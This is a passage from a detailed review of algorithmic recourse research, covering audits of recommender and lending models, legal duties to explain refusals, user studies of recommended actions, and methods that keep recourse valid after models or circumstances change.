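Curmei and colleagues calculate maximum reachability over one round of ratings and assume that nobody else's ratings change. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* relaxes both restrictions. It measures what a user could achieve over several rounds and adds a measure of *stability*, which is high when other users can do little to change that user's recommendations.

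The paper tests matrix factorisation and a recurrent neural network on MovieLens 1M. Users gained more influence over their own recommendations when they could act for five rounds instead of one, but they also became more exposed to other people's actions. Under matrix factorisation, in most pairs of users, one user could either transform the other's recommendations or hardly affect them. The neural network was more stable but gave users less influence over what they saw.

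The paper's conclusion states that more randomness raises reachability and lowers stability, but its list of contributions states the reverse. The experiments support neither version in full, because both lift and stability went up when the researchers made the system less random. At β = 5, several pairs of users and films had lifts of around 1,000. At β = 0.8, most lifts were slightly above 1, and the highest were around 10.

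These lifts do not show that a less random system gives people access to more films. Lift can rise simply because the present probability is tiny, as in the two-film example, and Curmei and colleagues warn of this for very large values of β. In their audit, they measured best-case probabilities directly and found that randomness raised the average.

The finding on stability cannot hold at every level of randomness either. In the experiments, stability rose on average as β increased from 0.2 to 6. But at β = 0 the system is perfectly stable, because it ignores everybody's ratings and so nobody can affect anyone else's recommendations. Every film has a chance of appearing, but users can't improve the chance of the one they want.

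The paper also tests a method for outside auditors, who can query a system but cannot see its internal calculations. The method searches for the best action by making small changes to the ratings and observing the results. It found smaller lifts than a search with full access did. An auditor who relies on it may therefore underestimate maximum reachability, in which case the estimate is no longer an upper bound on what users will see.

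### Sampling the reachable set

Most lending models are deterministic, so the same features always get the same decision. With these models, an applicant's best-case probability of approval is 1 if recourse is feasible and 0 if it isn't. Cheon and colleagues define *responsiveness* as the probability that a point drawn at random from the reachable set gets the target output, which can also take values between 0 and 1.

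They estimate it by sampling:

1. Group together the features that the rules link, such as years at an address and age.
2. Draw a random change for each group, and use a small integer program to check that it obeys the rules. If it doesn't, draw again.
3. Add any knock-on effects, which may themselves be random.
4. Combine the groups into one reachable point and ask the model for its prediction there.
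5. Repeat n times and calculate the share of points with the target output.

This has the same advantages as the complete lists that Kothari and colleagues build, and it also works for continuous features.

As with a partial list of reachable points, one approval in the sample proves that the applicant has recourse, but a sample with no approvals cannot prove that they have none. It can only support the claim that responsiveness is below some threshold τ.

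To see how large the sample must be, suppose that an applicant's responsiveness is exactly τ. Each draw then misses with probability 1 − τ, so n draws all miss with probability (1 − τ)ⁿ. If the auditor accepts a probability α of wrongly calling such a person unresponsive, this must be less than α, which gives

n > log α / log(1 − τ).

With α = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, the formula gives 28.4, so the auditor needs at least 29 draws. With τ = 0.01, the minimum is 299, and with τ = 0.001 it is 2,995. No sample is large enough for τ = 0, so sampling cannot prove that the applicant has no recourse.

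With a larger sample, the auditor can reach the same verdict even after some approvals. If one draw out of 46 is approved, the auditor can still conclude that responsiveness is below 10%. The auditor then certifies the applicant as unresponsive, even though the approved draw proves that they have recourse.

Cheon and colleagues checked the method on the German credit data, using an XGBoost model. They had made all the features discrete, so they could list every reachable point and calculate each applicant's true responsiveness. With 30 draws and a threshold of 10%, the estimates were off by 4.4% on average. The test wrongly flagged people as unresponsive 0.1% of the time and detected 88.0% of those who were in fact unresponsive.

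False alarms were much rarer than the permitted 5% because that limit applies to an applicant exactly at the threshold. An applicant with a responsiveness of 30% would get 29 misses in a row only about once in 31,000 tries. The test is weaker just below the threshold. An applicant with a responsiveness of 5% would get 29 misses in a row only 23% of the time, so the minimum sample would usually fail to flag them. The high detection rate suggests that most unresponsive applicants in this dataset had a responsiveness close to zero.

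An auditor needs more draws to estimate responsiveness than to compare it with a threshold. A 95% confidence interval no wider than 10 percentage points requires 402 draws, and one half as wide requires 1,574.

The knock-on effects in step 3 let an auditor include events that nobody chooses. Cheon and colleagues used them to test part of the United Kingdom's liver allocation model, which predicts how long patients would survive without a transplant. They simulated 1,000 patients without cancer, changed each one to have cancer, and checked whether the model then predicted *longer* survival, which would lower their priority. In one version, each patient with cancer also had a 30% chance of kidney complications and a 40% chance of going into hospital.

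They report that the model made this error for 12% of patients aged 40 to 59, and for most of the younger and older patients. However, they describe a test with 30 draws per patient and a threshold of 1%. By their own formula, that threshold requires at least 299 draws, so a test with 30 could not have flagged anyone. Either the threshold or the number of draws must be a misprint, so it is unclear how strong the evidence is for any one patient.

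### What uniform sampling measures

Cheon and colleagues draw uniformly from the set of permitted actions because an auditor may not know in advance which actions will expose a fault in the model, and uniform draws cover the whole set. Responsiveness therefore measures the share of the action set that leads to the target output, not how likely a person is to reach that output.

Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns at least $50,000, and an applicant earns $30,000. If the action set lets income rise to at most $60,000, a third of the possible incomes lead to approval, so responsiveness is 33%. If the auditor raises the ceiling to $130,000, responsiveness rises to 80%, even though the applicant's prospects have not changed. With the lower ceiling, the auditor treats a $29,000 raise as being as likely as a $1,000 raise. With the higher ceiling, the auditor treats a $99,000 raise as equally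 likely too.

Uniform sampling can also make a real route to a better outcome nearly disappear. This affects the study of 29,400 New York defendants, in which Cheon and colleagues found 5,084 people with "fixed" predictions of rearrest. They used a threshold of 1%, so "fixed" here means that the test put responsiveness below 1%. It does not mean that the prediction is the same at every reachable point. (They write that 17.3% of the defendants whom the model expected to reoffend had fixed predictions. But 5,084 is 17.3% of all 29,400 defendants, so the share among those expected to reoffend must be higher unless the model expected everyone to reoffend.)

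The purpose of the study was to find out whether predictions would stay the same even if defendants cleared their criminal records. The action set lets each count in a record fall to any lower whole number. If the number of arrests falls to zero, the other counts must be zero too. Consider a defendant with five arrests, two felonies, three misdemeanours, one violent offence and one sentence of probation or a fine:

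- If between one and five arrests remain, the other counts can take 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations of values, which makes 5 × 48 = 240 possible records.
- If no arrests remain, there is only one possible record, the empty one.

Suppose the model would change its prediction only for an empty record. One possible record in 241 would then lead to a better prediction, so responsiveness would be about 0.4%. (Defendants can also take part in programmes, but this multiplies both counts equally.) With 299 draws, there is a 29% chance that none of them is the empty record, in which case the test classifies the prediction as fixed. A much larger sample would make that result almost certain, because 0.4% is below 1%, even though this defendant has the route that the study was designed to find.

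An auditor who cares about one route should check it directly. Here, that means running the model for each person with an empty record, under each of the 16 combinations of the four programmes in the dataset. This takes at most 16 queries per person and gives a definite answer. Without that check, the 5,084 may include people whose predictions would change if they cleared their records.

The same issue affects the finding that most of these predictions could change once age at release was allowed to vary. Ages in the data run from 17 to 84. If the draws are spread evenly over that range, about half of them turn a 25-year-old into someone over 50. The rise in responsiveness then depends on both the width of the range and how heavily the model relies on age, so it is hard to compare with the rise for a yes-or-no feature such as drug abuse.

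Cheon and colleagues describe using *importance sampling* to draw actions that seem more informative more often. Each draw is weighted by its probability under uniform sampling divided by its probability under the new scheme. The weights correct for the uneven sampling, so the result still estimates responsiveness under uniform sampling. This method can find rare routes faster, but the estimate is still not a forecast.

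To forecast outcomes, an auditor would have to leave out the weights and sample each action as often as real applicants take it. Suppose 2% of refused applicants who earn $30,000 go on to earn $50,000 within a year. A refused applicant who earns $30,000 then has a 2% chance of approval within that year, whether the auditor's ceiling is $60,000 or $130,000.

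## Whether people are told about recourse and use it

The number of refused applicants who later raise their income depends partly on what the lender tells them. They have to learn that a route to approval exists, understand it, have the time and money for it, and want to take it.

### What lenders have to tell people

In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give people the specific reasons for a refusal or tell them that they can ask for the reasons. A lender must name the principal reasons, normally no more than four, and can't just write that the applicant's credit score was too low. Lenders often use standard codes, such as one for card balances that are too high compared with the credit limit. But the regulation's official interpretation doesn't require them to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so a lender can write "length of residence" without adding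 that the applicant hasn't lived at their address long enough.

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. It also gives people safeguards, such as the right to have a human step in and the right to contest the result. Article 15 lets them request "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether these provisions amount to a right to an explanation, because such a right appears only in the GDPR's preamble, which isn't binding.

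The EU's Court of Justice settled much of this argument in February 2025, in Case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although the contract cost only €10 a month and the customer's credit score was good (*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR*, 2025). The Court ruled that the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision (*Automated credit assessment*, CJEU press release, 2025). The agency must describe its procedure and principles clearly enough for people to understand which of their data it used. If it believes this would reveal a trade secret, an authority or court weighs the competing interests (*Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says*, MLex, 2025). The Court also suggested that it might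 be enough to tell people how far changes in their personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It matters most when a person makes the final decision with a system's help, because Article 22 of the GDPR covers only fully automated decisions. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main duties for high-risk systems, which are in a different chapter from Article 86.

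None of these laws requires a lender to offer applicants an action that would get them approved. In Kothari and colleagues' example, the model refuses all 42 people who have applied before and are 60 or over, and none of them has recourse. A US lender could truthfully give "previous application" as a reason, and an EU lender could truthfully add that the model would have approved them if they had never applied before. Neither statement gives these people anything to do, because they cannot undo an earlier application, but the second might help them contest the refusal.

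### Reasons or recommendations

A list of reasons can be more useful than a recommended action. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, compared the two in online experiments. Participants acted as career counsellors for fictional students who had failed to get an internship. They saw either one counterfactual, with skill levels that would have got the student hired, or a ranked list of the three most important skills, similar to the reasons on a US refusal notice. They then chose courses for the student, aiming to get a new application accepted as soon as possible. The employer's model did not take the course timetable into account.

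In the first experiment, with 100 participants, success rates were almost the same for the two formats, at 78.5% with the counterfactual and 77.2% with the reasons. In some tasks, the counterfactual's courses took three semesters, but another successful combination took two. Successful plans for these tasks averaged 2.90 semesters with the counterfactual and 2.47 with the reasons. Since every successful plan took either two or three semesters, about 90% took three with the counterfactual and about 47% did with the reasons. Most participants followed the counterfactual closely. Even so, 74% of participants preferred it.

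In a later experiment with 102 participants, showing two counterfactuals raised the success rate to 88.1%, compared with 72.3% for showing the reasons. But when neither counterfactual fitted the timetable, successful plans took 2.95 semesters on average, compared with 2.36.

The reasons worked well partly because students could improve every skill on the list, whereas a real refusal notice may list things that nobody can change. The participants were also planning other people's time, so the experiments measured how well people use advice to make a plan, but not whether they would spend two semesters carrying it out.

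### What people say they would do

Most recourse methods assume that people prefer small changes. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, tested this with 362 Japanese workers who were interested in a car loan. Participants submitted 16 facts about themselves, such as education, position and working hours, and waited two weeks for a decision on an imaginary application. Everyone received a refusal and five plans for reversing it, based on other people's profiles. One plan had the fewest changes, one had the smallest total change, and the researchers chose the other three at random.

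Participants rated from 1 to 7 how reasonable each plan was as an explanation for the refusal and how willing they would be to carry it out. The researchers dropped plans with changes that a participant considered impossible, which left 1,738 evaluations. Ratings of reasonableness were not significantly related to the number of changes (p = 1.00) or their total size (p = 0.35). Willingness to act was highest for the smallest changes and fell as plans grew, but soon levelled off. Beyond that point, researchers' usual measures of effort predicted almost none of the variation in willingness.

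The first result may be due to the design of the study. The imaginary lender refused any loan larger than a quarter of the applicant's income, and everyone had asked for a third. The plans left out both income and loan size, so none of them addressed the real reason for the refusal. One participant, whose plan was to telework for two to four hours a day instead of up to two, gave it the lowest rating for reasonableness and commented "Almost same". The participant was right to be sceptical, since the change would not have affected the lender's decision. The result on willingness is more useful, but participants were rating plans for an imaginary loan and didn't have to carry them out.

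People also disagree about which changes are hard. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) asked 20 online workers to choose between two ways of getting a loan approved, in 20 scenarios. One option always had the smaller total change, while the other always had the smaller total under weights that the researchers had set to reflect how hard each feature is to change. The workers chose the smaller unweighted change about 64% of the time, so the researchers' weights predicted only about 36% of their choices, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

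In a second study, with 41 people, Choudhury and colleagues learned separate weights for each person from 25 choices. They used a method that Rawal and Lakkaraju had proposed in *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons* (2024) but tested only in simulation. The method gives each feature f a number βf that is higher if the person finds the feature easier to change. The probability that they find f easier to change than g is

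exp(βf) / (exp(βf) + exp(βg)),

and the cost of changing f is −βf. In 15 new scenarios, participants chose between the option with the smaller total change and the one with the lower personal cost. They chose the lower personal cost 80.2% of the time.

These costs predict which of two changes a person would rather make, but not whether they would make either. Adding 10 to every β leaves all the probabilities the same because exp(10) cancels, so someone willing to make both changes could give the same comparisons as someone who would make neither.

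People often reject one or both recourse options. In 369 further scenarios, Choudhury and colleagues made the preferred option harder step by step until the participant changed their mind. One participant ruled out any credit score above 780 because it would take years of on-time payments. Another could not raise their income by more than 20% without changing jobs. Participants found both original options acceptable in only 32 scenarios. In the other 91%, knowing the person's limits mattered more than ranking the options. A model based on personal costs predicted the choice in 27 of those 32 scenarios, but Choudhury and colleagues note that they tested it on the data they had used to develop it.

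Other evaluations have been further removed from real applicants. In *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021), annotators pretended to be 100 people from a census dataset and judged whether the recommended actions seemed reasonable. In *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues found that methods based on pairwise comparisons did best, but only when language models supplied additional comparisons. Using language models this way makes it easier to build a cost function but provides no new evidence of what applicants do.

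### What people do with recommender controls

Recommender systems offer better evidence of behaviour, because users can often act with a single click. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, surveyed 300 adult YouTube users in the United States. Of these, 44% did not know that the "Not interested" button existed. Among those who knew, 82.8% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, so about 46% of the sample had used the button and about 10% knew of it but had not. Lack of awareness was a much bigger barrier to this easy action than unwillingness.

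Liu and colleagues also ran automated accounts that watched many videos on one topic and then tried to remove that topic from their recommendations. Repeatedly clicking "Not interested" removed 88% of the topic's videos from the homepage on average, but had little effect on the recommendations that appear next to a video.

Mozilla had found a much smaller effect in *Does This Button Work?* (2022), a study of 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension with a button for rejecting videos. Depending on the volunteer's group, each click sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or none. Compared with sending nothing, "Not interested" prevented 11% of similar unwanted recommendations, and "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%. The two studies measured different things, so their figures don't necessarily conflict. The automated accounts persistently pursued a single topic, while the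 volunteers rejected whatever they happened to dislike. A control that works well for persistent automated accounts can therefore do little for the people who use it.

### Simulated users

Two benchmarks from 2026 test how well recommenders respond to simulated users. *Can We Steer the Black-Box* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CtrlBench-Rec, in which language-model agents try to steer a recommender by clicking on items. The agents have three tasks: finding items from a target set, such as a film genre; moving recommendations towards a chosen mix of interests; and getting fewer popular items. The researchers start with 100 agents, group them by behaviour and combine what each group has learned into one agent, leaving 26.

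The table shows the percentage of target films that the agents found on MovieLens 1M within 20 rounds, for five recommender models.

| Recommender | 26 combined agents | 26 random agents | 100 random agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| NARM | 3.7% | 2.9% | 7.5% |
| SASRec | 9.0% | 6.6% | 15.5% |
| TwHIN-BERT | 12.1% | 7.2% | 12.6% |
| BGE | 27.4% | 23.4% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 13.9% | 10.1% | 20.1% |

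In these results, the 100 random agents found more films than the 26 agents in every system, although Zhou, Liu and colleagues write that their 26 outperform the original 100. The combined agents beat an equal number of random ones. A film counts as found if any agent finds it, so even the highest figure is for a group of agents, and a single user would usually find less.

When the researchers extended the test to 200 rounds, the best result levelled off at about 55%. Some other behaviour might still bring up the remaining films, although the researchers call this figure a strict upper bound. Less popular items were especially hard to find, and every method had found few of them after 40 rounds. In the second task, agents with an established taste needed about nine rounds before the recommendations shifted decisively towards a different interest. The agents kept clicking that long because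 the researchers had instructed them to, but a person might give up sooner.

Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026), in *SteerEval*, study recommenders that describe each user's tastes in a plain-language profile the user can edit. Their tests add a sentence to the profile, such as one saying the user does not want to see films in which the dog dies. The tests cover 19 genres and 75 content warnings, with ten users for each topic. After each edit, the system ranks 100 films, half of which match the topic. The researchers measure the probability that a randomly chosen matching film ranks above a randomly chosen non-matching one.

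Asking for more of a topic raised this probability by 4.8 percentage points on average, and asking for less lowered it by 2.7. Requests to avoid a genre lowered it by 6.5 points, but requests to avoid something covered by a content warning lowered it by only 1.7. Requests to avoid films in which a dog dies lowered it by just 0.1 points.

These results came from a system in which a language model scored each film. In a faster system, which measured how similar the profile was to each film's description, requests for less of a topic raised the probability by 4.7 points, probably because any mention of a topic made the profile more similar to films about it.

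Much of the weakness came from the language model's lack of information about the films. When the researchers told it which films matched the topic, requests to avoid something covered by a content warning lowered the probability by 17.2 points instead of 1.7. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so a newer model that knows more about films might also do better.

Both benchmarks can show that a control doesn't work, but not how many people would use one that does. The simulated users already have a goal, know how to pursue it and lose nothing by spending time on it. In SteerEval, a program writes the request. Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how much effort editing a profile takes or how long the effects last.

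Simulated applicants have a similar limitation. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) adapted Tominaga and colleagues' task to the German credit data and had AI models rate how willing they would be to carry out each plan. The models generally gave lower ratings to plans that scored higher on the usual cost measure, but this doesn't show that refused applicants would act as the models predict.

### Data that would link cost to likelihood

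To use cost as a measure of how likely people are to act, an auditor needs to know how often people take actions of a given cost. Researchers who simulate recourse usually have to assume these rates. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023), for example, gives each simulated person a fixed probability of acting in one version and a probability that depends on how far their score is from the approval threshold in another.

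Pairwise comparisons would be more informative if people could also choose to do nothing. If doing nothing has a β of 0, someone choosing between that and an action with value β takes the action with probability exp(β) / (1 + exp(β)). For β = −2 this is about 12%, and adding 10 to β raises it to almost 100%. Researchers could then distinguish people who would make either change from those who would make neither. The answers would still be about intentions, so researchers would have to check them against what people later do.

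To measure how many people use recourse, a lender has to track everyone it refuses, including those who never reapply. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people and recommends that they pay down their card debt. A year later, 50 have done so and reapplied, and nobody else has done either. If the lender looks only at repeat applications, it will find that everyone followed the advice, although only 5% of the people it refused did. The lender should also record who tried and failed, how long each attempt took, and what it told each person.

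Some of those 50 people might have paid down their debt anyway. To measure the effect of the advice, the lender could randomly assign refused applicants to receive either the legally required reasons alone or the reasons with a recommended action. If 3% pay down their debt in the first group and 5% in the second, the recommendation accounts for the difference of two percentage points. Recommender services can run a similar test by making a control more prominent for a random group of users and recording how many use it.

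The last step is to test the predictions on people whose data were not used to set the costs. If the cost function implies that 20% of them will act, about 20% should do so. The predictions should also hold within groups that differ in income, free time or caring duties. If 40% of applicants with savings act and nobody without savings does, a forecast of 20% could be right overall but wrong for both groups.

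## Whether the system still gives the promised decision after a person acts

Someone who follows a lender's advice may need a year or more to finish, and learns only then whether it worked. The advice is valid if the lender approves them after they follow it. According to *The Perils of Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), the usual promise is that the same model will reverse its decision, other things being equal. But by the time the person reapplies, the lender may be using a different model, or other things may have changed. Ferrario and Loi (2020) argued early on that counterfactual advice depends on time, so even feasible advice can fail.

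### Retraining the model

Advice that asks for the smallest change is the most fragile, because it only just gets the person to the approval threshold. Suppose a model gives 1 point per unit of income and 0.5 points per unit of savings, both measured relative to the average applicant, and approves anyone with at least 1 point. An applicant with an income of −1 and savings of 1 scores −0.5. The smallest change to a single feature that would get them approved is raising their income by 1.5 units, which brings the score to exactly 1. If the lender then retrains the model and the weight on income falls even slightly, the model will reject the applicant again.

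Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed choosing advice that would survive a range of future models. Their method, ROAR, looks for the new features x″ that minimise

max over δ in Δ of loss(f_{w+δ}(x″), 1) + λ · cost(x, x″).

Here w holds the model's present weights, δ is a change to them, and Δ is the set of changes the lender wants to allow for. The method alternates between finding the change in weights that makes the current advice perform worst and adjusting the advice to perform better under that change. For a neural network, it uses a linear approximation near the person's features.

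In the example, suppose each weight can move up or down by a fixed amount while the threshold stays at 1. The table shows how much the applicant's income must rise to guarantee approval.

| Largest change in each weight | Worst weights for income and savings | Rise in income needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.4 | 1.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 and 0.2 | 2.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 0 | 3 |
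| 1 | 0 and −0.5 | no rise is enough |

The applicant has to do more to get this protection, even if the model never changes. The protection covers only models in the set. Upadhyay and colleagues assume that each update is small, and in their tests on real data they allow changes of up to 0.1. Someone who takes two years to act may face several updates, which can add up to a larger change, and a lender can also add a new feature or raise its threshold. Even within the set, ROAR doesn't guarantee approval, because it balances the worst-case loss against the applicant's effort and may produce advice that would still leave the applicant rejected by some of the models.

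To test the method, Upadhyay and colleagues trained one model on initial data and another on changed data, then checked whether advice based on the first model worked under the second. The change in the German credit data was a correction of coding errors. The California small-business loan records came from different years, and the student records came from two Portuguese schools. The table gives the results for logistic regression, with the effort required of a person measured as the total change in features.

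| | German credit | Business loans | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still valid, Wachter and colleagues' method | 54% | 31% | 29% |
| Still valid, Ustun and colleagues' method | 53% | 16% | 43% |
| Still valid, ROAR | 94% | 98% | 67% |
| Cost, Wachter and colleagues' method | 1.02 | 3.57 | 8.37 |
| Cost, Ustun and colleagues' method | 0.85 | 1.50 | 5.29 |
| Cost, ROAR | 3.13 | 3.14 | 10.88 |

Nearly all the advice worked under the first model, but after a single update about half or more of the older methods' advice stopped working, while most of ROAR's still worked. ROAR's advice cost two to nearly four times as much as that of Ustun and colleagues' method, although the paper's introduction states that ROAR does not substantially increase costs. A theorem in the paper puts an upper limit on the extra cost, but the limit is very loose, because for a guarantee with 95% probability, one of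 the terms it adds is already 1.22 times the largest distance between any two people in the data.

How much an applicant must do depends on which model changes the method guards against. ROAR's simplest set allows every weight to move by the full amount at once, in whichever direction hurts the applicant. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) instead limits the combined size of the weight changes, which can reduce what the applicant must do. ElliCE protects against models that predict about as well as the present one, on the assumption that a lender is unlikely to adopt a much worse model.

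### Using a forecast of the next model

A lender often has some idea of how its model will change, for instance because it plans to tighten its policy. Kayastha, Gkatzelis and Jabbari (2024), in *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, use such a forecast without relying on it completely. They define the price of advice under a given model as the loss plus λ times the cost, and then measure two kinds of regret:

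- *Robustness* is the advice's worst-case price minus the lowest worst-case price that any advice could achieve.
- *Consistency* is its price under the forecast model minus the lowest price possible under that model.

Lower values of both "robustness" and consistency are better, and zero is best. The method minimises β × robustness + (1 − β) × consistency. It does not use the forecast when β = 1 and relies on it fully when β = 0.

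Suppose the weights in the example could move by up to 0.5, but the lender expects only the income weight to change, from 1 to 0.9. Under that forecast, the applicant is advised to raise income by 1.56 units instead of 3. If the income weight falls to 0.8 instead, the applicant scores 0.94 points and is refused.

Kayastha and colleagues found that giving up a little robustness often made the advice much less demanding if the forecast was correct. With full reliance on the forecast, however, performance worsened sharply as the forecast became less accurate. Nobody knows in advance how accurate the forecast is, so the lender has to choose β by judgement, and the applicant bears the consequences.

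They also show that the robust problem isn't convex even for simple models such as logistic regression, so a method like ROAR, which improves its answer in small steps, can get stuck at advice that isn't the best available. Their own algorithm changes one feature at a time and updates the worst-case model whenever a feature's value crosses zero, because the most damaging change in its weight switches direction there. They prove that it finds the best advice for such models at β = 0 and β = 1, but not for values in between. In their experiments, it ran 10 to 100 times faster than ROAR and often achieved higher validity at lower cost, though costs still rose steeply as validity approached 100%.

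### Robust methods on equal terms

In *Recourse Bench*, Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) ran 27 recourse methods in a single framework. For seven methods designed to be robust, they generated advice using a model trained on the German credit data, then checked it against a model trained on the corrected version of that data. Their formula for *future validity* counts advice that works under both models.

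With a small neural network, Kayastha and colleagues' method had a future validity of 100%. The next best method reached 76%, ROAR 68%, and the worst 34%. The test covered at most 50 refused people and one change of data, so the ranking is only rough. On the COMPAS data, again with a neural network, Kayastha and colleagues' method produced no valid advice, even for the model in use at the time. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every purpose.

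Their results also show that total distance can hide how many features a person must change. ROAR changed all seven features in the COMPAS data and all 20 in a credit dataset, while Wachter and colleagues' method changed one in COMPAS and about eight in the credit data. Ahmed and colleagues point out that advice to change so many features would overwhelm people. It may also be impossible to follow, because the credit features they describe include sex and age group. They meant to hold those two fixed, but a method that changed all 20 features must have changed them too.

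### When circumstances drift

Advice can fail even if the lender doesn't change its model, because the applicant's features may change for other reasons while they are acting. Suppose an applicant is 10 points short of approval and rising living costs lower their score by another point each month. Advice worth 10 points works only if they complete it immediately, while advice worth 15 points works if they complete it within five months. An action that takes a year has to be worth 22 points.

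De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, prove general versions of this for a model that stays fixed. If the world is stationary, meaning that it fluctuates without a trend, the best advice for a group of similar people remains the best over time. For any fixed safety margin, there is some trend that would eventually exhaust it, though the theorem doesn't show that such a trend is likely. They also prove that nobody can work out the best advice for a particular individual in advance unless the future contains no randomness. Issuing new advice when the old advice fails does not solve the problem, because the new action also takes time and the applicant may miss the target again.

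Their own method replaces the fixed margin with a forecast. It simulates many versions of the person's features on the date the person expects to finish acting, then looks for an action that works across the simulations. The table shows average validity on a loan dataset to which the researchers added an artificial trend. They used the first 50 time steps to learn how the features change.

| Time step | Best robust method without a forecast | Method with a forecast |
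|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92% | 82% |
| 60 | 65% | 89% |
| 70 | 66% | 84% |
| 100 | 39% | 72% |

The forecasting method did better partly because it told people to raise their income, the feature the trend was affecting, while the other methods left income out. But its 72% is an average over ten runs with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points. That is close to the largest possible spread for an average of 72%, so the advice must have worked for nearly everyone in some runs and hardly anyone in others. On COMPAS, the forecast underestimated the trend, and by step 100 the method had fallen behind the best alternative, at 78% compared with 87%. On census data, the trend made little difference to the better methods.

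De Toni and colleagues simulated the trends because they lacked suitable public data on people who reapply. Banks hold such records but rarely share them. It is therefore unknown how quickly real advice goes out of date.

### When advice undoes itself

Advice can also cause the change that makes it fail. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that screens applicants for programming jobs. Its model has learned that good programmers tend to have busy profiles on GitHub, a site where people share code. The company could therefore advise rejected applicants to post code more often, which they could do with a program that posts automatically.

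Suppose the company has records of 100 people with busy profiles, 80 of them qualified, and 200 with quiet profiles, 40 of them qualified. It interviews people if at least half of those with similar profiles are qualified, so it rejects everyone with a quiet profile. If n of them follow the advice without becoming better programmers, and the company adds them to its data, the qualified share of people with busy profiles becomes

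(80 + 0.2n) / (100 + n).

The share of people with a busy profile who are qualified stays at or above one half as long as no more than 100 people follow the advice. If all 200 do, it falls to 40%, and the refitted model rejects everyone with a busy profile, including the 80 qualified people who never needed advice. The company would probably have to interview some of the early followers to discover that they were unqualified. Early followers would therefore get what the advice promised, but later followers would not.

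König and colleagues call advice *performatively valid* if the refitted model still accepts everyone the original model would have accepted, whatever share of the new data comes from people who followed the advice. This is guaranteed if a company that knows an applicant's new features would learn nothing more about how qualified they are from finding out that they had followed advice. König and colleagues prove that, if no hidden factor influences more than one of the variables, this condition can fail in only two ways. Both involve *effect variables*, which are features, such as GitHub activity, that result from being qualified but do not cause it.

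Recourse can fail after the model is refitted if the advice changes an effect of being qualified rather than a cause. It can also fail when the advice changes a genuine cause, such as a degree, if the company used an effect variable to decide whom to reject. In one example, applicants' independence affects whether they are qualified but is hidden from the model. The model accepts people with degrees because 55% of them are qualified. Among people without degrees, it rejects those with no GitHub activity, all of whom have low or middling independence. If these people take a degree, only about 18% of them become qualified. They look the same as other graduates on paper, so they lower the proportion of graduates who are qualified. Once they make up 20% of the data, the refitted model rejects every graduate.

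The company can rule out both problems by ignoring effect variables, but its predictions may be much less accurate. A weaker remedy is to keep using them but never advise anyone to change them. König and colleagues prove that this is enough if the hidden influences on an applicant are drawn afresh before the next decision, or if they stay the same and as much can be inferred about them from the features after the action as before. Many simple models meet the second condition, including those that add up causes and random noise.

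König and colleagues refitted models on data in which a third came from people who had followed advice. They compared ordinary counterfactual explanations, counterfactual explanations that account for how features affect one another, and a method that recommends only actions likely to make the person qualified. On data about college grades, the acceptance rate of people who had acted fell by nearly 80% under each of the first two methods. It did not fall under the third, either on these data or in any of the simulations. The researchers had deliberately made features that are effects of being qualified easier to change, so the first two methods were bound to recommend changing them. The experiments therefore show how much damage such advice can do, but not how often real lenders give it. The researchers also assumed that the company knows which features are causes, which it seldom does.

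### When places are limited

If the number of approvals is fixed, advice can fail even when the model stays the same and nobody cheats. Suppose 300 people apply for 100 loans, with one person at each whole-number score from 401 to 700. The lender approves the top 100, so the cutoff is 601. It tells the 200 people it refused that they needed 601 points, and 50 of them raise their scores to exactly 601.

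Now 150 people have at least 601 points, but there are still only 100 loans. The 99 people with 602 or more come first, which leaves one loan for the 51 people tied at 601, including the 50 who followed the advice. If the lender picks among them at random, each has a chance of about 2%.

Whether a target score is high enough depends on how many other people aim for it. If the lender had told the same 50 people to aim for 651 and all of them had managed it, they would have got loans. The cutoff would have risen to 651, and the 50 people with scores from 601 to 650, whom the lender originally approved, would have lost theirs. If 100 people had reached 651, 101 people would have been tied for 51 loans, so the advice would have worked for only about half of those who followed it.

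According to *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026), if a share α of applicants can succeed, at most α/(1 − α) of those initially refused can get a place later. With 100 places for 300 people, α is one third and the limit is one half, which is reached only if all 100 people originally accepted lose their places. Jabbari's measure of validity counts everyone who was refused, including people who received no advice, so it would be 25% in the case where all 50 people who followed the advice succeeded.

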